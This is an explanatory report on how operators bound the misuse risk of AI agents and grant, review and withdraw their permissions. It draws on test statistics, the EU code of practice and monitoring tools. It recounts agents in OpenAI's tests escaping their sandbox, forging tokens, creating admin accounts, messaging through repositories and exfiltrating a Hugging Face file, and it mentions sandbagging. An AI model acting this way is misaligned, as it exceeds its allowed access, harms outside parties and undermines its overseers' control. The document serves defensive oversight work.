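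The limit doesn't predict how often an agent will misbehave. An agent with ten clean runs may well have a misbehaviour rate of zero, but ten runs are too few to distinguish it from an agent that misbehaves a quarter of the time.

The formula also assumes that testers are looking for one kind of misuse, named beforehand. With many kinds, there is a greater chance that at least one is much more common than its absence from the tests suggests. *CITE* (2026) gives a stricter formula that covers every unseen outcome at once, if each run has only one outcome. With a 5% allowance for error, 59 runs give an upper limit of about 8.8% on the rate of each kind of misuse that hasn't appeared.

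Many rare kinds of failure can add up to a large risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore bounds the combined probability of all the kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen, and the bound holds no matter when they stop testing. The researchers tried it on samples from 4,961 recorded coding sessions whose failures they had already classified, so they could compare the bound with the true figure.

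### From one run to a year of use

If an agent has a chance p of misusing its access in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The last column of this table shows that chance for the invoice agent's 250 runs a year, if the true rate equals the upper limit.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit per run | Chance of misuse within 250 runs at that limit |
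|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 14,600 | 0.02% | 5% |

To be 95% confident that the chance of any misuse across all planned uses is at most 5%, an operator needs about 58 test runs without misuse for every planned use. About 250 planned uses would therefore require 14,600 runs, which would cost about $2.5 million at $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy. Tests of invoice processing should be much cheaper, but few companies would run 14,600 of them.

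A clean test is weak evidence even about an equally long period of use. After 59 runs without misuse, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misuse rate is about 5% per run. At that rate, there is a 95% chance of at least one misuse in the next 59 runs. An analyst who considered every rate equally likely before the test would put the chance of at least one misuse in those runs at about half.

The problem is greater for developers, whose models run far more often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion users run agents continuously, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run can still happen many times.

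### Runs that are not independent

Sixty clean runs might consist of ten tasks that the testers repeated six times each. If the agent behaves almost the same way every time it gets a particular task, the five repeats add very little. Survey statisticians often use this approximation:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0, the 60 runs count in full and the upper limit is 4.9%. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 17 independent runs, which give a limit of 16%. With ρ = 1, they are worth ten, and the limit is back at 26%.

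Running sixty different tasks would usually be better than running ten tasks six times each, because runs of the same task can be linked. Runs can also become linked when one agent finds something another left behind, as happened in AISI's July tests.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes evaluation data as nested, with responses inside tasks and tasks inside wider groups. A hierarchical model accounts for this by estimating how much tasks differ as well as the overall rate, but it can still understate uncertainty. In Pilditch's simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An operator should treat a limit calculated from a few dozen clustered runs as approximate and probably too low.

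### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A clean record shows only that no run ended in misuse, although some runs may have come much closer to it than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They call this the query's elicitation probability, using "elicitation" in a different sense from the testers' elicitation described earlier.

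The riskiest queries matter most in a large deployment. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and find that the highest scores tend to follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose that one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in a thousand has at least 1%. Moving from one in a hundred to one in a thousand multiplies −ln p by two thirds. If each further tenfold step also multiplies it by two thirds, the worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%, although no query in the test exceeded about 1%.

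When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about requests for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a danger is negligible or serious, but much too rough for deciding between, say, a 1% and a 3% risk. In their forecasts of the single worst query for such requests, the average error was about fiftyfold, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

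In another experiment, closer to an operator's problem, the researchers gave a model many sets of standing instructions like those an operator might write, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used the results to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer across a larger collection of instructions. When no instructions in the test had made the harmful answer more likely than not, the forecast was off by an average of 14 percentage points. Answers to such questions are also indirect evidence of whether a model would misuse a password.

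If query i causes the behaviour with probability pᵢ, the overall risk from n queries, each asked once, is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This risk can be high even if no single query is likely to cause the behaviour, or a few queries may account for nearly all of it. An operator who finds that one type of task causes most of the risk can withhold that task and let the agent continue its other work.

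These forecasts assume that queries in real use resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. They also extrapolated no more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they did.

Other researchers make the rare event more common and then correct the estimate for that change. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* samples from an altered model that fails more often, and weights each run according to how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimate becomes unreliable if the altered model seldom fails in the ways the original would. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion,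 including one that breaks the event into a series of less rare stages.

Attacks that take several steps can be tested in stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a budget of attempts. For example, diverting a payment might require an agent to take over the package server, then obtain the stored password, then enter a false order. Testers could start separate runs at the beginning of each step. If 39 runs from each starting point were all clean, the upper limit for the whole chain in a single attempt would be about 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%, with the same 95% confidence as before. This takes 117 runs, while testing the whole chain from the beginning would take about 3,000. The staged limit is valid only if the agent has no other route to the money and the artificial starting points resemble the positions it would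 actually reach.

### Errors that more runs do not reduce

All these limits apply only to one model with one set of tools, prompts and computation. If testers stop every run after 10 million tokens and see a thousand clean runs, the rate at 10 million tokens is probably below 0.3%, but these runs don't limit the rate at 100 million tokens. The other causes described earlier, such as weak tools or a model that deliberately underperforms, have the same effect. A narrow interval can make the problem worse by encouraging people to trust the score.

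AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that tests with fixed budgets underestimate capabilities especially for newer models, so an allowance for elicitation error based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

Since no formula gives the size of this error, operators use a safety margin. One kind is to act before the model reaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold for removing an agent's command-line access is a full takeover of The Last Ones, the operator could remove it when a model completes 25 of the 32 steps. This works well when capability rises gradually. Stelling and colleagues argue for margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. That is a good reason to have one, but a sudden enough jump would pass the early trigger and the threshold together.

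An operator can also add an allowance for better tools or a larger budget. A tenfold larger budget improved results on that range by up to 59%, so if a model completes 16 steps with the smaller budget, the operator could treat it as capable of about 25. This is better than a guess, but it covers only improvements that somebody has already measured.

The strictest approach is to treat a capability threshold as crossed whenever tests cannot rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A poor test then leads to tighter access, which gives developers a reason to test well. But a determined sceptic can always imagine a better attack,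 so testers should specify in advance which result would count as ruling the danger out.

### The safety margin in the EU's code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment, and the safeguards. The code's examples for the assessment are "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". Its examples for the other two include improvements in capability after the test and people getting round safeguards.

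The code also includes requirements meant to reduce the error itself. Evaluators must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what relevant malicious users could achieve. They must also test the model with tools and surrounding software that match those it is expected to have in use. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A developer comparing a new model with an older one that it considers safe must allow for missing information and measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

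It gives no number for any of these margins. A developer must describe and justify its margin to the EU's AI Office, and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. Leaving the number open seems reasonable for risks as different as hacking and biological weapons, but two developers could report the same test result, choose very different margins and both comply.

The code is voluntary and applies to developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, according to a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. An ordinary company deciding what its coding agent may do is not among them, but it could still borrow the idea of historical accuracy by recording how much later tests raised earlier estimates and basing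 its margin on that record.

### A rule for granting permissions

An operator can combine these uncertainties with the stakes in a simple rule. Grant a permission if

benefit > upper-bound probability of misuse × loss from misuse.

The operator divides the benefit of a permission by the loss it could cause to get a break-even probability, and grants the permission only if the upper bound on the probability of that loss is below break-even. The loss should include harm to outsiders, such as the companies that agents broke into during tests last summer.

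Suppose a coding agent maintains a small online shop. It could have permission to read the code repository, write to it, and deploy new versions to the live site. The repository contains no passwords or customer data, so a leak would cost about £200. The agent writes to a separate branch that an engineer reviews, and nothing runs that branch automatically, so cleaning up a malicious change would cost £400. A bad deployment could close the shop until somebody restored the previous version, at a cost of £5,000. The benefit of each permission is the staff time it saves per task, beyond what the permissions before it save.

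The company ran the agent 300 times on a copy of the shop, with all three permissions and its normal instructions, and saw no misuse. Taken at face value, this put the upper limit on the misuse rate at 1% per task. A reviewer then noticed that the test consisted of 30 tasks with ten nearly identical repeats each, so it counted as only about 30 independent runs. That raised the limit to 9.5%. The runs also lasted only an hour, whereas real sessions can last a day. In the company's earlier tests, longer sessions had at most doubled the rate of misuse, so the company doubled the limit to 19%.

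| Permission | Benefit per task | Loss from misuse | Break-even probability | Limit of 1% | Limit of 9.5% | Limit of 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | £50 | £200 | 25% | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Write to the repository | £60 | £400 | 15% | Grant | Grant | Refuse |
| Deploy to production | £80 | £5,000 | 1.6% | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |

Nobody saw the agent do anything wrong between the first decision and the last. The company withdrew two permissions because it had learned that its test was less informative than it seemed. The agent kept its permission to read, because even at the widest limit the company would lose at most £38 per task on average, for a benefit of £50.

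Instead of refusing to let the agent deploy, the company could reduce the loss from a bad deployment. If the agent's new versions went to a tenth of customers at first, and software restored the old version when orders dropped, a bad deployment might cost £500. The break-even probability would then rise to 16%, so the company could allow deployment at a limit of 9.5%, but not at 19%.

The rule works for each task separately because benefits and losses both add up over repeated use. It does not work this way if a single loss could end the business.

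### Expected value and worst cases

Using an upper bound is a compromise between two other rules. An expected-value rule uses the average probability of misuse, given what the operator knows. If an analyst considered every rate equally likely before testing, that average is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs. Under a worst-case rule, the operator assumes that misuse will happen and considers only whether the company could bear it.

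Suppose the shop had 100 clean, independent runs and no doubt about elicitation. The average would be about 1% and the expected loss from deployment £49 per task, so an expected-value rule would permit deployment. The upper limit would be 3%, which gives a loss of £148, so the upper-bound rule would refuse it. If the company can bear any single loss up to £1,000, a worst-case rule allows reading and writing but refuses deployment, regardless of the test results.

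Expected value makes the best use of the evidence if the starting assumptions are sound and no loss is ruinous. But it is the easiest of the three to get badly wrong, because a small error in a tiny probability greatly changes the result when the loss is huge. A poor test can't distort the result of the worst-case rule, but the rule also ignores benefits and the evidence from good tests.

For very large losses, the upper-bound rule gives nearly the same answers as the worst-case rule. The number of clean, independent runs an operator needs to justify a permission is roughly 3 × loss / benefit. Deployment in the example needs about 190, but it would need about 187,000 if a bad deployment could leak customer records at a cost of £5 million. In practice no test will justify that permission, so the company has to reduce the possible loss or refuse.

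After dealing with the intolerable outcomes, an operator can use the upper-bound rule to set the other permissions and expected value to compare the options that remain.

### The cost of caution

A rule based on upper bounds will refuse some permissions that would have been safe. If the shop makes 20 deployments a month, refusing the agent costs £1,600 in staff time, even if the agent would never have misused the permission. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which can entrench measures that don't work by acting too early, or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive evidence. An operator can restore a permission much more easily than a government can repeal a law. This favours restricting early, provided that someone keeps track of what the refusals cost.

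Cautious assumptions also compound. In the example, the company took a 95% limit, treated the repeats as worthless and then doubled the result. Each step was defensible, but the final 19% could be many times the true rate. Anterola and colleagues specify which assumptions in their estimates of harm from hacking lean towards caution and which do not. An operator should keep a similar record, or three people may each add a margin without knowing about the others'.

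The more serious objection is that margins are arbitrary. The company had no statistical basis for choosing to double its limit. Developers are no more precise, and all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. But the operator doesn't need the exact margin, only to know whether a reasonable one would change the decision. Starting from 9.5%, the company would still let the agent read the repository unless the margin exceeded a factor of about 2.6. It would refuse deployment even without a margin. Only the decision about writing depends on whether the right factor is above or below about 1.6, so the margin is worth debating only for that decision.

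### When to test further

More testing may cost less than a restriction. Its value depends on whether the result could change a decision and how much that change would be worth. Another hundred runs would be of little use for the reading permission, because the company would grant it at any limit it thinks plausible.

For deployment, suppose first that elicitation is not in doubt. The company has the equivalent of 30 clean runs and needs 186 to bring the limit below 1.6%, so it would have to add 156 runs on new tasks, at perhaps £20 each. If it considered every rate equally likely before the first test, the chance that all 156 will be clean is 31/187, or about 17%. The company can stop at the first misuse, so it should expect to pay for about 56 runs, or £1,120. If the agent passes, each deployment is worth about £53 after subtracting the expected loss. The extra testing therefore pays for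 itself if the company expects more than about 130 deployments before it replaces the model:

£1,120 / (0.17 × £53) ≈ 130.

At 20 deployments a month, that takes six or seven months, so a company that replaces its model every quarter should probably keep an engineer in charge of deployment. If similar agents have a long clean record, the agent is more likely to pass, which makes testing more worthwhile.

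Testers can also save money by stopping when further runs would add little. AISI's open-source tool optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true success rate, and updates it as results arrive. It stops testing a task, or a whole group of tasks, when the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. By default, when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which makes it less quick to stop. Otherwise, a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts might look like one that never succeeds.

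Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, most with 2,000 planned trials. It would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, changing the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The tests were ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the main experiment never triggered the tool's extra caution for success rates near zero, which Pilditch checked separately. The reduction may be smaller in tests of long attacks, where testers can run only a dozen trials to begin with.

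The tool's usual target, an interval five percentage points wide, also doesn't suit the decisions in the example. It is narrower than the company needs for reading, where the break-even probability is 25%, and too wide for deployment, where the break-even probability is 1.6%. Pilditch distinguishes stopping at a chosen precision, as optstop does, from stopping when the evidence is strong enough to settle a question. An operator setting permissions would usually want the second, and would keep testing until the interval lay entirely above or below the break-even probability.

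Neither method reduces elicitation error. Results can be stable enough to stop a test early and still be wrong. But AISI notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and evaluators can put the tokens they save on repeated runs toward longer ones. In the shop's case, a few day-long sessions with better tools would show whether doubling the limit was reasonable, which another 300 one-hour runs could not.

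## Revising and withdrawing permissions

A test result applies only to the model, tools and environment that the testers used. If any of these changes, the result may no longer justify the permissions based on it, even if nobody has edited the policy.

### Changes that leave the policy as it was

The invoice agent signs in to the order database with a credential that identifies its account but not the model using it. If the company or its supplier switches to a newer model, that model therefore gets all the same permissions, even though it can be much more capable. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the three models that AISI tested on Zero Energy all came out between July and November 2026, but only the two newer ones could take over the network.

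Software can also change while keeping the same product name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates of cyber capability, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

Extra tools or computation also make a test of an agent out of date. Better elicitation raises the estimate of the agent's skill without changing the agent, so it shows that the permission was too wide from the start.

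Changes to neighbouring systems are the hardest to notice because someone else usually makes them. An engineer might store a password on the build machine without knowing that an agent could access that machine. Sometimes the risk grows without anyone in the company doing anything. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI recognised that the machine they were running on had a version of the Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They fetched an exploit for it, adapted it and took full control of the machine. OpenAI warns that security gaps can also arise from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, so reviewers who assess each change separately might approve them all.

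### Reopening a grant

The people who make these changes often don't know that they affect an agent, so the operator should decide in advance which events require a review of the agent's permissions. The invoice company might use these rules.

| Event | Access during the review | Evidence that restores or extends it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | The old model keeps working; the new one gets only the permissions of an untested model | Tests of the new model on a copy of the company's systems |
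| New tools, longer runs or more computation | The agent works without the addition | A new reach graph, and test runs that include the addition |
| A higher capability estimate for the same model | The company withdraws the permissions that protect its most valuable assets | A change to the surroundings that closes the route |
| A new password, service or published flaw nearby | The company blocks the route, or suspends the permissions that lead to it | A failed attempt to use the route after the repair, and a search for others |
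| An alert about the agent's behaviour | The agent stops | An explanation of the alert, a repair, and a search for anything the agent left behind |

Keeping the old model at work during a review avoids most of the disruption. This is no longer possible once the supplier retires the old model, so the company should start testing the replacement well before then. The evidence should also be relevant to the reason for the review. A week without incidents is almost no evidence if the agent was suspended that week.

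Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, argues that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for what it does. He says the head of security should control what the agent can access and how quickly somebody can stop it (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). This division is sensible, but the business leader benefits from the agent's work and may be too eager to switch it back on. At the invoice company, either the finance director or the head of security could suspend access, but both would have to agree to restore it.

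### Pausing and restarting at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI connected an alert system to the monitors that read its models' reasoning. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

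This rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop a test, reversing the default that OpenAI's on-call staff applied in June, when they let a test continue after an alert. People still have to carry out the rule, but OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

Thirty minutes is too slow for some attacks. On 26 June, agents obtained an administrator's token for OpenAI's package service at 20:15 and had used it to create two administrator accounts by 20:37. In the later break-in at Hugging Face, though, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to high-level access across several clusters, so a pause in the first hour would have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before that break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after learning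 what to look for, and the page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July on too little evidence. On 6 July, after engineers had rebuilt the package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. This showed that those three requests no longer worked, but not that every other request would fail. The tests resumed the next day, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

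Since the incident, OpenAI has restarted each workload separately, with conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even the less risky hacking tests. This takes longer than approving a model once for every use, but it makes sense because the same model can have access to very different things in different jobs. OpenAI also plans to define who may approve a restoration.

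A shutdown also requires a complete list of what is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the suspect family of research models was off. On 29 July, they found and shut down another, little-used version.

### An expiry date from the growth of capability

No list of events will cover every change, so a grant should also expire. Nandakumara describes companies that intend to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". With an expiry date, the agent loses the permission unless somebody renews it. This date limits how long an operator relies on an old assessment, whereas the leases described earlier last minutes and limit exposure within a task.

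One way to choose the date is to look at how fast cyber time horizons are growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI thought the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

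If the doubling time is D months, the horizon grows in t months by a factor of

2^(t/D).

A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 in a year. If a company started with an agent that had a 16-minute horizon and kept upgrading the model in step with the trend, the agent's horizon would be about 94 minutes a year later, but the figure in the old assessment would still be 16 minutes.

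Other estimates differ. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports one by Lyptus Research, which used ten professional security experts. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's tests of software engineering, a related but broader skill.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 12.7 months |
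| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 9.0 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 7.4 months |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 6.7 months |

To set a date, the operator estimates how much the agent's horizon could grow before the grant became unsafe. If that factor is k, the grant should last at most

D × log₂ k months after the test.

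Suppose the invoice company's agent can reliably complete attacks that take an expert two hours, and a security consultant thinks taking over the package server would take an expert six. The agent's horizon would have to triple to reach six hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would take 7.4 months, so the grant should end that long after the test. If the test was already three months old when the company made the grant, the grant should last 4.4 months.

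The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Under the November estimate, the company would have allowed 12.7 months. If the horizon actually doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 13 hours by then, more than twice what the attack required.

### Limits of the calculation

The 4.7-month estimate may already be too long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result does not depend on any one of them, but the calculation uses few models.

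The tests also measure the strongest models poorly. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI keeps the token limit low even though this reduces scores, because with a higher limit the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Experts timed fewer than half of the tasks and estimated the rest, so the task lengths are approximate.

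An 80% success rate is also a lenient standard for an operator worried about a single break-in, because an agent with a two-hour horizon may occasionally complete a six-hour attack. The company could use a smaller k, but the trend doesn't determine how much smaller.

Performance on a particular task can jump even when average performance grows smoothly. Performance on the Zero Energy range jumped in the roughly two months between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". An expiry date should therefore set the latest time for a review, and a new model should trigger one immediately.

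The calculation also concerns the best available models, so a company that keeps the same model, tools and token budget has no reason to expect its agent's skill to double every few months. The agent's permissions still need an expiry date, because new flaws become public and the company's systems change, but the company can base the date on how often those things happen. Outside attackers will probably improve in the meantime. KBY Technologies reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are likely out of date, and expects openly downloadable models to reach comparable skills during 2027.

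### Permissions that tighten as risk rises

An agent may start to misbehave between reviews. In October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that grant access for each task and restrict it as an agent's risk rises, according to *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026). Microsoft's announcement, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), compares agents to a company's own staff.

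Microsoft's documentation for a related service, Entra ID Protection for agents, shows what a risk level can measure. Microsoft explains that the service learns an agent's normal activity and then looks for departures from it. It lacks many of the clues that help with human accounts, such as the user's device and location, because an agent can obtain access without anyone signing in. Microsoft lists five signals instead:

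- the agent uses resources outside its normal pattern;
- its sign-ins suddenly increase;
- it repeatedly fails to get access to something;
- it acts for a user whose own account looks risky;
- an administrator confirms that an attacker has taken it over.

A second service can then block an agent whose risk level is too high.

Most of these signals measure unusual use of an account, which is only loosely related to harm. The invoice agent could add one false line to the payment list each day while using a familiar resource at a normal rate. The baseline may also include misbehaviour. The first known file that an agent left in OpenAI's package service dates from 20 April, so software that learned its baseline in early May might have treated such files as normal. In May 2026, all of Microsoft's agent detections were offline, meaning they came after the event, which may be too late to stop an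 agent from copying a repository.

Legitimate agents also do unusual things, since a new kind of request may require a resource they haven't used before. At the end of the financial year, the invoice agent might open hundreds of archived orders for the first time. Microsoft's claim that "legitimate agents are unaffected" by these blocks is therefore hard to accept as a general rule. Microsoft lets administrators mark a sign-in alert as a correct detection of unusual but harmless activity, such as a planned security test, so harmless activity evidently does cause alerts.

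False alarms are expensive mainly because misuse is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, of which two involve misuse. If a monitor catches both and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 100 of its 102 alarms are false. If each false alarm stops the agent for a day and costs £200, the total is £20,000 a month, and the monitor is worth having only if each catch saves more than £10,000. If an alarm instead suspends only the agent's permission to write, and a person can clear a false alarm for £20, that threshold falls to £1,000.

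An attacker who has stolen an agent's credential could trigger alarms on purpose to stop the agent's legitimate work. Tightening access in steps is therefore better than blocking the agent at the first alarm, provided the remaining permissions don't allow serious damage.

These rates are invented, and Microsoft's statement about legitimate agents is a vendor's description of its own product. Before relying on such a system, an operator should look for an outside evaluation that reports missed attacks and false alarms separately, or run the system for a month without letting it block anything and count both kinds of error.

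### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawing a permission prevents further use of it but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. An invoice agent that has read a price list, for example, may still have the list in its context after losing access to it. The operator can delete that context, along with any notes or long-term memory, but can't delete an email that a supplier has received.

Cancelling an access token does not delete files already downloaded, and copies can spread within hours. On 12 July, OpenAI's agents used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account to a machine at another company. A few hours later, an agent downloaded a second copy into OpenAI's systems.

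Credentials cause more trouble because an agent can use them to get further access. On 9 July the agents obtained one-year tokens for the package service. A 20-minute lease offers little protection if the agent can use that time to get a token that lasts a year.

On 13 July agents stole the package service's signing key, which lets its holder create tokens that the service accepts. They left key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the service that anyone could read. Six days later, agents running on a different model found them and made themselves administrators. Even if OpenAI had shut down the original model on 14 July, the second model could still have got in. To stop this, the operator has to replace the signing key, which also cancels honest users' tokens.

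In the first hours of OpenAI's clean-up on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. Hugging Face also had to act, because only it could replace its own credentials.

When withdrawing an agent's permissions, an operator should first stop the agent, then replace every password and key it could have read, search for accounts and files it created, and warn anyone outside the organisation who is affected. Withdrawing access can't protect information such as a price once a competitor has learned it, so the operator has to protect that kind of information when first deciding what the agent can access.

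### How many organisations could check

Permissions are much easier to revise or withdraw when the operator has a record of what the agent did. Without one, the operator has to assume that the agent read and copied everything it could reach. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz reports, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

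*Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by the identity software company Okta, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta sells products for managing such access, so it has an interest in an alarming result. But respondents in both surveys were describing their own organisations, so they had a reason to make things sound better than they were.

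In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. When the model behind an agent without a defined owner changes, there may be nobody responsible for reviewing the agent's permissions.
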